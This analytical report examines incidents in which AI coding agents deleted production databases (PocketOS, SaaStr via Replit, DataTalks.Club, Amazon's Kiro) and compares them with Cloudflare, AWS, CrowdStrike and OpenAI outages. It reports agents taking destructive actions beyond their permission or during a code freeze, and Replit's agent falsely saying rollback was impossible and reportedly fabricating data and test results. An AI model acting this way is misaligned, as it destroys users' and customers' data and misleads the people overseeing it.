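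Railway knew about the difference between the dashboard and the API before PocketOS lost its data. One of its employees had explained the difference to the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April, and had called the deletion immediate and permanent. The employee did not mention disaster backups in that thread. Perhaps Railway had no usable copy of that volume, or perhaps Crane got his data back because his post reached millions of people and the chief executive, attention that most small customers could not count on.

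The 48-hour delay also doesn't protect against commands run inside the database, as another Railway customer discovered some weeks later. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reports that such a command had erased the bookings and financial records of a children's science education business. The customer asked for the disaster backup described in Railway's blog post, but was told that the PocketOS safeguards cover the deletion of a volume, and this volume was intact even though its contents were gone. An agent with a database password could run the same command, and the delay would not save the data.

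### Replit and SaaStr

The PocketOS agent accurately described the deletion when Crane asked about it. In July 2025, however, an agent gave its user false information that could have caused him to lose his data.

A coding agent from Replit, a platform for building applications with AI, deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin was trying it out. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, discovered the deletion on the ninth day. He had declared a code freeze, which bars changes to the software, and had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

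The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* lists this claim as incorrect and adds that the agent had reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results. The Stack (2025) quotes a description of the rollback feature as covering database changes as well as code. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data he could still recover.

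Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and later said the data had been restored, according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*. He also said that an agent working in development had deleted production data, so this case also lacked a barrier between the two environments. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's remedies included separate databases for development and production and a better rollback.

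### DataTalks.Club

In the DataTalks.Club case, human decisions played a larger part. Alexey Grigorev, who runs this online school for data engineering, was using Claude Code in early 2026 to move another of his websites to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He wanted that site to share infrastructure with the school's course platform. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude advised against this, but Grigorev did not think a separate set-up was worth the cost.

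He managed both sites with Terraform, the infrastructure tool that also destroyed user accounts in one of Tang and colleagues' cases. Terraform keeps a state file, a record of the real servers and databases it controls. Grigorev had switched to a new laptop and left this file behind. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and created duplicates.

Grigorev then wanted to remove the duplicates. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in his newsletter alexeyondata, explains that the agent unpacked an archive of his Terraform files and replaced the current state file with an older one without Grigorev noticing. The agent then ran terraform destroy, which removes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev let it run because he thought the file listed only the new duplicates. It actually listed the production system, so the command removed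 the database, the network and the servers.

Grigorev wrote on X that the course platform went down and 2.5 years of students' homework, projects and leaderboards disappeared (post reproduced by deepakness in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*). The automatic snapshots were gone too. Grigorev paid for a faster support plan, and Chandler reports that AWS restored the data within 24 hours.

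A small set-up mistake on the new laptop, which Fortune (2026) calls the root cause, led to the duplicates. But the deletion also required the agent to swap the state files and Grigorev to approve the destruction without checking what it would remove. He had also turned off the agent's permission prompts, according to Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?* Terraform worked correctly and deleted exactly what the state file listed.

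Grigorev mainly blamed himself. Chandler quotes him saying he "over-relied on the AI agent" to run Terraform commands. Grigorev added backups in more places, a daily test that restores them, and settings in Terraform and AWS that block deletion. None of the preventive measures Chandler lists concerns the agent.

### The three cases compared

| | PocketOS | SaaStr | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
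| Date | April 2026 | July 2025 | Early 2026 |
| Agent and model | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | Replit's agent, model unclear | Claude Code, exact model unclear |
| Trigger | A credential mismatch in staging | Unclear; the agent mentioned empty query results | An outdated state file during a clean-up |
| Permission | An account-wide token in an unrelated file | Access to production from development | Access to AWS through Terraform, with permission prompts off |
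| What was lost at first | The live database and access to its backups | Records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies | The whole production system, its database and snapshots |
| Recovery | About two days, then 30 minutes of work | Restored, according to Masad; duration unclear | Within 24 hours |
| Who else felt it | Car rental firms and their customers | Apparently nobody outside the experiment | Students of the online school |

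All three owners recovered their data, but that does not mean deleted databases are usually recovered. A company that loses everything may never say so publicly, and the two other Railway customers had less success with the provider. In the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases, recovery also depended on a cloud company still having a copy that the owner could not reach.

### What an agent's confession is worth

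Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane treats this as testimony, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing", and many news reports put the confession in their headlines.

The reply, like the explanations that agents gave in Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. The model was continuing an exchange that already contained the deletion and Crane's demand for an explanation, and a remorseful answer is a likely continuation whatever led to the command. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* points out that agents run on the same obsequious models as consumer chatbots. The Verge's *PocketOS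 maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* also advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot itself.

The wording of the confession gives another reason for doubt. The system rule that the agent quotes forbids destructive git commands unless the user requests them. Git is a program that records changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The deletion went against the spirit of the rule but did not literally break it, though the agent may have broken other rules that Crane had set. Chandler's opening sentence leaves out the word "git" and repeats the agent's harsh judgment of itself as fact, saying that the agent ignored a ban on destructive commands in general.

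Replit's agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. It also wrote that it had "panicked", which nobody can check. According to Tom's Hardware, the count of lost records, 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, also came from the agent.

A confession is still useful as a list of things to check. Railway's records can show which request arrived and which token it used, and the session log can show which files the agent opened and whether it looked up the volume before deleting it. Testing the agent's stated reason takes an experiment. Engineers could recreate the situation many times in a sandbox and tell the agent in half of the runs that the volume belongs to production. If the agent deleted the volume only in the other runs, its claim that it guessed wrong would be much more credible.

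### How far the harm spread

The SaaStr deletion was close to a contained failure because it hit a project that Lemkin had started as an experiment. The DataTalks.Club deletion was organisation-wide because it stopped the school's course platform and affected its students.

PocketOS is harder to classify. The damage passed through one company to its customers, which makes it an organisation-wide failure, but those customers were businesses that depended on the same software, so it also resembles a very small systemic failure. Crane does not say how many rental firms lost their records. The same deletion at a supplier with thousands of business customers would almost certainly count as systemic.

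The harm did not spread any further in any of the three cases. The credentials worked only on the owner's systems, so the agent could not touch anyone else's data. A deletion also does not spread to other firms the way a faulty software update does. The rental firms lost what PocketOS had stored for them, but they kept working by using their payment records, calendars and emails, which were held by other companies.

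PocketOS shared a weakness with every other Railway customer, since a single API call could delete a volume. At least two customers lost volumes this way within eleven days, but these were separate failures because each began with its own mistake. Railway removed the weakness for all its customers at once when it added the 48-hour delay.

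## Amazon's outages and the dispute over their cause

Outsiders know what happened at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club mainly because the owners wrote about it in detail. Amazon has said much less about several outages between December 2025 and March 2026 that journalists linked to its AI tools. Most of the evidence comes from employee leaks and company denials. The two sides disagree most about whether to blame the AI or the access people gave it.

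### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, some customers of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows companies what they spend on the cloud. The Financial Times linked the outage to an AI agent in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises their account, the 13-hour outage began after engineers let Kiro, a coding agent Amazon had launched in July 2025, make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set of cloud resources it was working on.

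Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer who ran it. Changes like this normally need a second person's approval, but this one did not. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had at least twice let an agent fix a problem without intervening, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The other incident involved Amazon Q Developer, another of Amazon's AI coding tools.

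On 20 February, Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The error was in a role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon also said that the event affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and led to no customer inquiries. It called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted.

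The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. Amazon does not deny that Kiro was in use. It called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" and said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies the deletion.

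Amazon also calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* reports that a spokesperson later said the second event took place elsewhere in Amazon. The dispute is therefore about which part of the company it affected, not whether it happened. Amazon's post gives no details of the second event, so AI's role in it remains unclear.

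The technical details of the December deletion are uncertain. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Kiro ran a "teardown-and-replace" in CloudFormation, Amazon's tool for defining infrastructure in code. That would make the deletion less bizarre, because CloudFormation automatically replaces some resources when an engineer changes certain settings. But LowEndBox's *The New Reality* quotes a column in The Register, apparently by Quinn, that bases this version on Reddit posts, comments and Amazon's statement. It is therefore a plausible guess by someone who knows AWS well.

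Quinn also objects to the phrase "one of 39 regions". He says Cost Explorer failed across AWS's entire China partition, which is separate from the rest of its cloud. AWS told The Decoder that the outage affected one of its two regions in mainland China. Both accounts could be right if the two regions share a single copy of the service.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists AI as the main cause of the event and notes that Amazon disputes this. Software assigned the label automatically, so it adds little to the evidence.

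### Four incidents in a week

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to the Financial Times (cited in Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). In the longest, on Thursday 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their account pages for about six hours. More than 22,000 people reported problems to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*). Amazon attributed the outage to a "software code deployment".

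Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's shops, asked engineers to attend a 10 March meeting about the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes the meeting's briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note's list of contributing factors included new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards. The note did not specify which incidents the meeting would cover, so it does not show that AI caused the six-hour outage.

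Someone removed the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. Roytburg credits the Financial Times with seeing both versions, while Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, credits CNBC with reporting the deletion. Amazon may have removed the reference because it was embarrassing or because it was premature. The draft is good evidence that people inside Amazon suspected AI of contributing to a pattern of outages, but it was written before a discussion of the causes and isn't the result of an investigation.

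In a second rebuttal, published on 11 March, Amazon says that the incidents were unrelated, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, Amazon says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Roytburg quotes the same passage with "agent" in place of "AI tool". In both versions, a person carried out the change, whereas Kiro reportedly acted by itself.

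The same post describes the cause of that incident as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the bad advice. Amazon says its systems let one engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. That may well be the more important fault, but it doesn't explain how the error began. An engineer who had read the old page directly might have made the same mistake. However, the word "inferred" suggests that the tool drew a conclusion the page did not state, and an engineer reading the page might also have noticed its age.

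### Which outage cost the most orders

The figures for lost orders come from internal Amazon documents that Business Insider reported on. NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages* repeats them:

| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| What customers saw | Wrong delivery times at checkout | No checkout, prices or account pages |
| Orders lost | About 120,000 | 6.3 million |
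| Reported cause | Amazon's AI tool Q, in part | A change that skipped the formal documentation and approval process |

Amazon does not confirm these numbers in either of its posts. If they are right, the 2 March disruption is probably the one AI-related incident that Amazon acknowledges, and it accounts for less than 2% of the orders lost in the two outages. A failure to follow procedure reportedly caused the much larger outage. An AI tool could have played some part in the change behind that outage too, but Amazon denies it, and the documents, as NDTV describes them, do not mention one.

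Many commentators have missed this difference. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for example, opens with the six-hour outage and treats the week as an example of what happens when companies use immature agents without enough oversight. The documents give some support for that interpretation of the smaller incident, but almost none for that of the larger one.

### The disputed sign-off rule

The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* and Wharton both describe this as a new requirement. Amazon says in its March post that it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools, and it told Rogelberg that no such sign-off is required.

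The Financial Times may have changed its wording. In the text that SoylentNews (2026) copied from Ars Technica, the engineers "will now require" sign-off, which describes a new rule. Another copy of the article has only "require", which could describe an existing rule. This may be one of the corrections that Amazon says the newspaper made.

Business Insider's documents describe a different set of rules, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that can directly affect shoppers. Engineers who change these systems must have two people review their work, record the change in an approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell said the purpose was to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. According to NDTV, the rules cover all code changes to these systems, whether or not an engineer used AI.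 Amazon could therefore be right to deny having special rules for AI users, even though it made approval stricter for everyone who changes these systems.

Amazon itself has confirmed less. After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access. The company says it "updated internal guidance" after the March incidents but gives no details. Its posts do not mention the 90-day reset.

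In October 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced a revised guideline for software engineers that emphasises the outcome of their work over the tools they use. This fits Amazon's earlier position that engineers are responsible for what their tools do, but it is not evidence about what caused the outages.

### Could anyone have made the same mistake?

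Amazon's main argument about the December outage is that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is true but incomplete. The Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume in April 2026, for example, apparently did so without an agent. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

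Middleton's point supports Amazon's emphasis on access, but it also makes "user error" a strange description. The engineer who started Kiro may not have been the one who set up the role. If Amazon gave the engineer broader permissions than anyone expected, whoever manages permissions there is partly responsible for the error.

Critics reply that a person with the same permissions would rarely have chosen deletion. Tech Between the Lines' *When Your AI Coding Tool Breaks Production* (2026) reports that the engineers had asked Kiro to fix a minor bug and that it deleted the whole environment instead. The comparison with "any developer tool" leaves out this choice, because an agent picks the command itself rather than running one that a person picked. The PocketOS agent made a similar choice when it deleted a volume to fix a login problem. However, nobody has published the exact task Kiro received,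 which weakens the critics' argument. If the CloudFormation account is correct, an engineer might also have triggered the same replacement with an ordinary settings change.

Clubic's *Problème IA ou humain ?* makes a similar criticism. It grants that Amazon's position is technically defensible, but argues that a human developer would have had to justify the choice to a colleague, while Kiro had nobody to stop it. That comparison is not quite fair, because the engineer in this case did not need a colleague's approval either. An engineer working by hand could have made the same choice, though perhaps with more reason to hesitate, knowing that they would have to explain an outage.

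Amazon and its critics can both be right, because the outage needed a permission and a choice:

| | Kiro chooses deletion | Kiro chooses a smaller repair |
|---|---|---|
| The role allows deletion | Cost Explorer goes down | Cost Explorer stays up |
| The role forbids deletion | AWS refuses the command and Cost Explorer stays up | Cost Explorer stays up |

The outage required both excessive permissions and the agent's choice to delete, so changing either would have prevented it. Amazon is right that a correctly configured role would have blocked the deletion, but that does not mean AI played no part. The critics are right that the agent's choice mattered, but even a cautious agent with excessive permissions could still cause an outage with one bad guess.

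The safeguards Amazon added after the outage do not settle whether user error caused it. The Decoder finds it awkward for Amazon's user-error explanation that the company made peer review mandatory only then. But a reviewer can catch a colleague's bad command as well as an agent's, so Amazon would have had good reason to require review even if it believed user error was the cause.

Amazon also has a commercial motive to protect Kiro's reputation, because it sells the tool to AWS customers. Quinn says he cannot recall AWS publicly demanding a correction after a routine outage, but Amazon published two such demands in three weeks once reporters mentioned AI. Its posts therefore deserve careful reading, though Amazon knows far more about the outages than its critics do. The anonymous employees may have motives of their own, since the company had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January.

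### What would measure the agent's share

The record of the Kiro session would be the most useful evidence. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, so unless the default failed, someone had either changed that setting or approved the deletion. The Financial Times' sources say that engineers let the agent work without intervention, which suggests that the setting had been changed. If an engineer read the request and approved it, the case would be more like DataTalks.Club, where Grigorev let the destructive command run. Amazon's internal report on the outage probably records which happened.

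To learn what a person would have done in the agent's place, which a session record could not show, Amazon could recreate the fault in a copy of the system, give Kiro the same task and permissions many times, and give the same task to a group of engineers. If, to use invented numbers, Kiro deleted the environment in 10 of 100 attempts and the engineers did so in 1 of 100, both sides would be right. Engineers would sometimes make the same mistake, as Amazon says, but Kiro would make it more often, as its critics suspect.

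If the agent's rate of deletion is pₐ and the engineers' rate is pₕ, then (pₐ − pₕ) / pₐ is the share of the agent's deletions that would not have happened with an engineer in its place. With the invented numbers, that share is (10 − 1) / 10, or 90%. If the two rates were equal, the share would be zero and "coincidence" would be a fair description.

In the same test, a properly limited role would probably prevent all of these deletions, so the share attributable to the permission would be close to 100%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because each deletion needed both conditions. There is therefore no single correct way to divide the blame between AI and access control by percentage.

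A broader test would compare how often changes made with and without AI cause incidents. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That would be reassuring if it had compared similar changes to similar systems, but its public statement included no figures. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that reviews code with AI, told Nolan that companies can easily measure the increase in output but not yet "the causality of what happens after".

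Counting the incidents that involve AI tools would not be enough to show that the tools caused them. Clubic reports that Amazon's management wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. When most developers use these tools, many incidents will involve an AI tool that did nothing to cause them. This is the best argument for Amazon's claim that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

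AI could also contribute to outages without writing the faulty code. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that some people rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, told Rogelberg that tools that produce code faster can disrupt how companies check and deploy it. But job cuts could have a similar effect. The Financial Times reported that several Amazon engineers blamed lay-offs for a rise in urgent incidents, which the company disputes. A fair comparison would need to separate the effect of AI from that of having fewer people to review each change.

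### How far the outages reached

The Cost Explorer outage only just qualifies as organisation-wide. It interrupted a service that customers used, so it was more than a contained failure, but customers' own servers and databases kept running. They could not see their cloud bills for 13 hours, a delay that companies can usually tolerate.

The March outages were also organisation-wide, and many people noticed them because Amazon is so large. A small online shop might lose a few dozen orders in a six-hour failure, while Amazon reportedly lost millions in the same kind of failure. The outage of 5 March also resembled a systemic failure in one way, because independent businesses that sell through Amazon's site probably lost sales too. The published figures don't separate their losses from Amazon's.

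If Amazon is right that the four March incidents were unrelated, they do not count as one common-cause failure. Even if careless use of AI had contributed to all four, the shared cause would have been confined to one company. Amazon says the incidents were limited to its retail systems, so they did not take down the many outside companies that run on AWS. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 did disrupt Snapchat, Venmo and other services, but Amazon attributed it to a bug in its automation software.

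## How faults spread through shared services

The AWS outage of October 2025 disrupted companies that had made no mistake themselves, and a fault at Cloudflare did the same on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, where it speeds up pages and filters out attacks. Most of the traffic through this network stopped, and visitors to its customers' websites saw an error page. The fault began in a pipeline that feeds a machine-learning model, but the model itself made no error.

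### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or a program. The model bases its estimate on traits of the request, called features, which are listed in a file. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network, because the people behind malicious bots change their tactics quickly.

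In its post-mortem, a public report on the causes of a failure, Cloudflare (2025) describes how this file brought down the network:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. The change let users see details of a second, underlying database that they could already use indirectly.
2. The query that builds the file asks for the columns of a table by name but does not specify a database. It now found the columns in both places and returned duplicates.
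3. The duplicates became extra features, and the file doubled in size.
4. The distribution system sent the larger file to all the machines, as it did with every new version.
5. The software on those machines reserves memory for at most 200 features and normally uses about 60. The new file went over the limit, and the software had no instructions for handling the resulting error, so it crashed.

The numbers don't quite fit, since twice 60 is only 120. Cloudflare also says the query's response "more than" doubled in length, so the list of features probably grew by more than the file's size suggests.

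The first errors appeared at 11:20 according to the main text of the post-mortem and at 11:28 according to its timeline. Engineers stopped the creation of new files at 14:24 and had deployed a good file everywhere by 14:30, which ended most of the disruption. The last services recovered at 17:06.

Requests handled by the newer version of Cloudflare's software failed. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also turned away many human visitors. The broken file, not a misclassification by the model, caused these wrong scores too.

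### Why Cloudflare took two hours to find the cause

An automated test detected the errors at 11:31, but the team was not confident that the file was to blame until 13:37.

The delay happened mainly because the network kept recovering. Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually across a group of database servers, so each new file was good or bad depending on which server had run the query. Every five minutes, the network could recover or fail again. Internal errors rarely behave like this, so the team suspected an attack, particularly because several large attacks had happened recently.

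Cloudflare's status page then went down too. The page runs on another company's systems, so some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both Cloudflare and the page, but this was a coincidence. The first symptoms were also misleading because they appeared in Workers KV, a storage service that depended on the failing software, and engineers spent time trying to repair it.

Cloudflare rolled out the permission change in stages, but it did not use a staged rollout for the file that reached the machines serving customers. The staging therefore made the fault harder to diagnose without limiting the damage.

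ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on independent monitoring, found that a significant percentage of the monitored services that depend on Cloudflare were returning errors within minutes. AI companies were among those affected. OpenAI reports that a faulty configuration at a networking provider kept some people from opening ChatGPT's website between about 11:30 and 14:40 UTC that day. It does not name the provider, but the times closely match Cloudflare's outage. OpenAI's mobile apps and API kept working, so a coding agent that used an OpenAI model through the API would probably have been unaffected.

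### A cascade inside AWS

Ordinary automation caused the AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services use. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates a name into a network address. Because DynamoDB's addresses change constantly, AWS uses software to update them. A planner writes plans that list the correct addresses, and three independent copies of an enactor put the plans into effect.

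The fault was a race condition, a bug that appears only when several processes happen to run in an unlucky order:

1. One enactor was unusually slow. Before starting, it checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, which was true at that moment.
2. While it worked, the planner wrote newer plans, and a second enactor applied one of them.
3. The slow enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one, because it did not repeat the check.
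4. The second enactor then ran a clean-up that deletes outdated plans. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this removed every address for DynamoDB in the northern Virginia region.

From 11:48 PM Pacific time, no program could make a new connection to DynamoDB through its usual address in that region. The automation could not repair the damage. Engineers identified DNS as the source within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 AM, but other services continued to have problems for nearly twelve more hours.

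This second, longer part of the outage was a cascade. EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers, has a management system that regularly renews a "lease" on each physical machine. The renewals needed DynamoDB, so leases expired during the night. Servers that were already running stayed up, but customers could not start new ones. When DynamoDB came back, the management system had so many leases to renew that the attempts timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and all the leases were back by 5:28 AM.

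The backlog then spread to the system that connects new servers to the network, and some new servers started without a working connection. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic across many servers, regularly check those servers and remove any that fail. These checks began to fail on healthy servers, so the load balancers took working capacity out of service. Engineers had to switch off the automatic removal at 9:36 AM to stop the errors.

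ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) names Slack and Atlassian among the companies affected, and heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was crippled for hours. Dividing AWS into regions contained some of the damage, since customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them. But for about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not use a common type of login in any region, because Redshift looked up user groups in northern Virginia.

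### CrowdStrike's content file

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs on its customers' computers and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it released a file that crashed Windows machines around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

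CrowdStrike sends out two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor's code go through a staged rollout, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content files, which tell the sensor what patterns to look for, had no staged rollout, and the customers' choice of version did not apply to them. *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (CrowdStrike, 2024) stresses that the file held configuration data, not code, but the file could still crash the code that read it.

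The underlying mistake dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new type of detection rule. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one part of the software expected each rule to use 21 inputs, but another part supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the tests and the company's first rules accepted any value for the twenty-first input, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the rules in the July file did specify a value. An automated validator approved the file because it also assumed there were 21 inputs. When the sensor tried to read the missing input, it read past the end of its data, and Windows crashed.

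CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Machines that had been offline for that period were unaffected, but withdrawing the file did not repair those that had already crashed. Their owners had to start each one in safe mode, a restricted mode for repairs, and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of sensors were back online after five days and about 99% after ten.

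### What the three outages have in common

In each outage, automation spread a fault to many machines or customers faster than a person could have intervened. Cloudflare's file reached the whole network within minutes of being created. CrowdStrike's file crashed millions of machines in little more than an hour, and a single deletion at AWS immediately removed the addresses for a whole region.

A staged rollout would almost certainly have helped CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. Both files crashed the software that read them, so a trial on a few machines would have quickly revealed the problem. The AWS case is less similar because nobody was releasing a new version, but the automation there also applied one plan to the entire region without trying it in a smaller area first.

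Cloudflare and CrowdStrike send out updates quickly because attackers adapt quickly, and a customer who waits a day for a new rule is exposed for that day. But testing an update can take less than a day. Cloudflare already waited up to five minutes between versions of its file, and loading each version on one test machine would have added little to that wait. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for its content files and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

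The bugs had also been present for some time without causing trouble. CrowdStrike released four rules of the new type between March and April 2024, and all worked. Cloudflare's query had returned correct results while it had access to only one database. Each success gave engineers more reason to trust the system, although none of these successes involved the condition that later caused the failure.

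Many organisations depended on all three companies, and few of them could have prevented the harm. An airline that used CrowdStrike could not have known that two parts of the sensor were built for different numbers of inputs.

How long the outages lasted depended heavily on whether engineers could still send a repair to the affected machines. Cloudflare's distribution system kept working, so the company used it to replace the bad file everywhere within minutes of testing the fix. CrowdStrike's customers had to repair crashed computers by hand. AWS was somewhere in between, since it restored the addresses in under three hours but the systems that depended on them could not handle the backlog.

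### When a model service stops

Model services have had similar failures. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's products failed for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* attributes the outage to new telemetry software, which OpenAI had deployed to measure how its systems were running and make its services more reliable.

OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of computers that work together. Each cluster has a control plane, which manages the computers, and a data plane, which does the work that customers ask for. The telemetry made every computer in a cluster send the control plane requests that took a lot of computing to process, all at once. In the largest clusters, which have thousands of computers, these requests overwhelmed the control plane. The data plane could have run for a while without it, but the data plane's programs relied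 on the control plane's DNS to find one another.

OpenAI had tested the telemetry on a staging cluster, which was too small to show the problem. The rollout to all clusters took 29 minutes. At first, the computers could still use stored copies of the addresses they needed, which took about 20 minutes to expire. By the time services began to fail, the telemetry was on almost every cluster. A staged rollout therefore has to leave enough time between stages for a fault to appear.

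Engineers identified the cause at 3:16 PM Pacific time, the same minute customers first noticed a problem. But removing the telemetry required access to the control planes, which were too overloaded to respond. The last cluster recovered at 7:38 PM. Cloudflare's engineers, by contrast, needed two hours to find the cause and less than an hour to fix it.

A second outage, on 26 December 2024, began outside OpenAI. Montti reports in *OpenAI Blames Cloud Provider For ChatGPT Outage* that a cloud provider's data centre failed and took OpenAI's databases offline. Copies existed in another region, but the provider had to switch over to them by hand, and ChatGPT took more than seven and a half hours to recover fully.

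The following disruptions at OpenAI are among the longest or most widely reported of 2026:

| Date | What failed | Duration | Published cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | Some API requests | 36 hours, on and off | Timeouts during authentication |
| 20 April | ChatGPT, and logins to other products | 1 hour 42 minutes | An overloaded authentication system |
| 25 July | The API, ChatGPT and Codex | About 2 hours | None at the time |
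| 11 November | Logins, sign-ups and several ChatGPT features | About 10 hours | None in the news reports |
| 25 November | ChatGPT conversations and the cloud version of Codex | 4 hours 24 minutes | None at the time |

The 36-hour figure is the least informative. Its source, IsDown's *Elevated 401 errors for API endpoints* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of a status page, which classes the incident as minor and describes the errors as intermittent. Customers who retried a request may hardly have noticed. Parts of ChatGPT also kept working during the 10-hour disruption, which International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?* reports from IsDown's data. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) measured the November duration, and its worst rating that day was that "some users" were having problems.

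The shorter outage of 25 July probably did more damage per hour because three products failed together. *Globalni izpad ChatGPT-ja*, a Slovenian news report, puts it between about 11:00 and just after 13:00 Central European time. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counts it as OpenAI's fourth incident in four days and reports that the platform has 900 million weekly users and 10 million users of agents.

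The published causes have little to do with the models. OpenAI says that in the outage of 20 April, a brief disruption overloaded the system that authorises requests to ChatGPT. Programs retried their failed requests, which added to the load and prevented the system from recovering, much as the queue of expired leases did at AWS. In July 2026 some users could not log in because an infrastructure provider carried out maintenance by mistake. OpenAI says that the maintenance affected a database of user identities and that the models continued to run. ilert, a company that sells incident-management software, explains that the remaining copies of the database could not carry the full load.

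An outage usually stops coding agents' work. International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* reports that developers had trouble starting or resuming tasks in Codex on 1 December 2026. Businesses that had built OpenAI's models into their systems also reported interruptions to their workflows and automated tasks during an outage on 3 September, according to Reporter.gr's *Παγκόσμιο κρασάρισμα για το ChatGPT*. An agent that loses its model halfway through a database change could leave the change half finished, though neither report describes this happening.

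UNN's *ChatGPT has experienced a major outage* (2026) lists a headline reporting that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on 3 September. The three competing services could have failed together because of a shared cause, such as a common network provider, or more simply because users of one service rushed to another and overloaded it. User reports are not reliable enough to show which. Early on 1 December, more than 80% of the complaints on Downdetector were about ChatGPT, although the incident affected only pages showing API usage. Without a published cause, it would be wrong to count 3 September as a common-cause failure across providers.

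The number of incidents is also a poor guide to how much time customers lost. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) calculates that OpenAI had at least one open incident during 60% of the hours in July and 9% of those in August. These figures count a broken billing page the same as a complete outage. They cover only one provider, so they can't show how OpenAI's reliability compares with that of its competitors.

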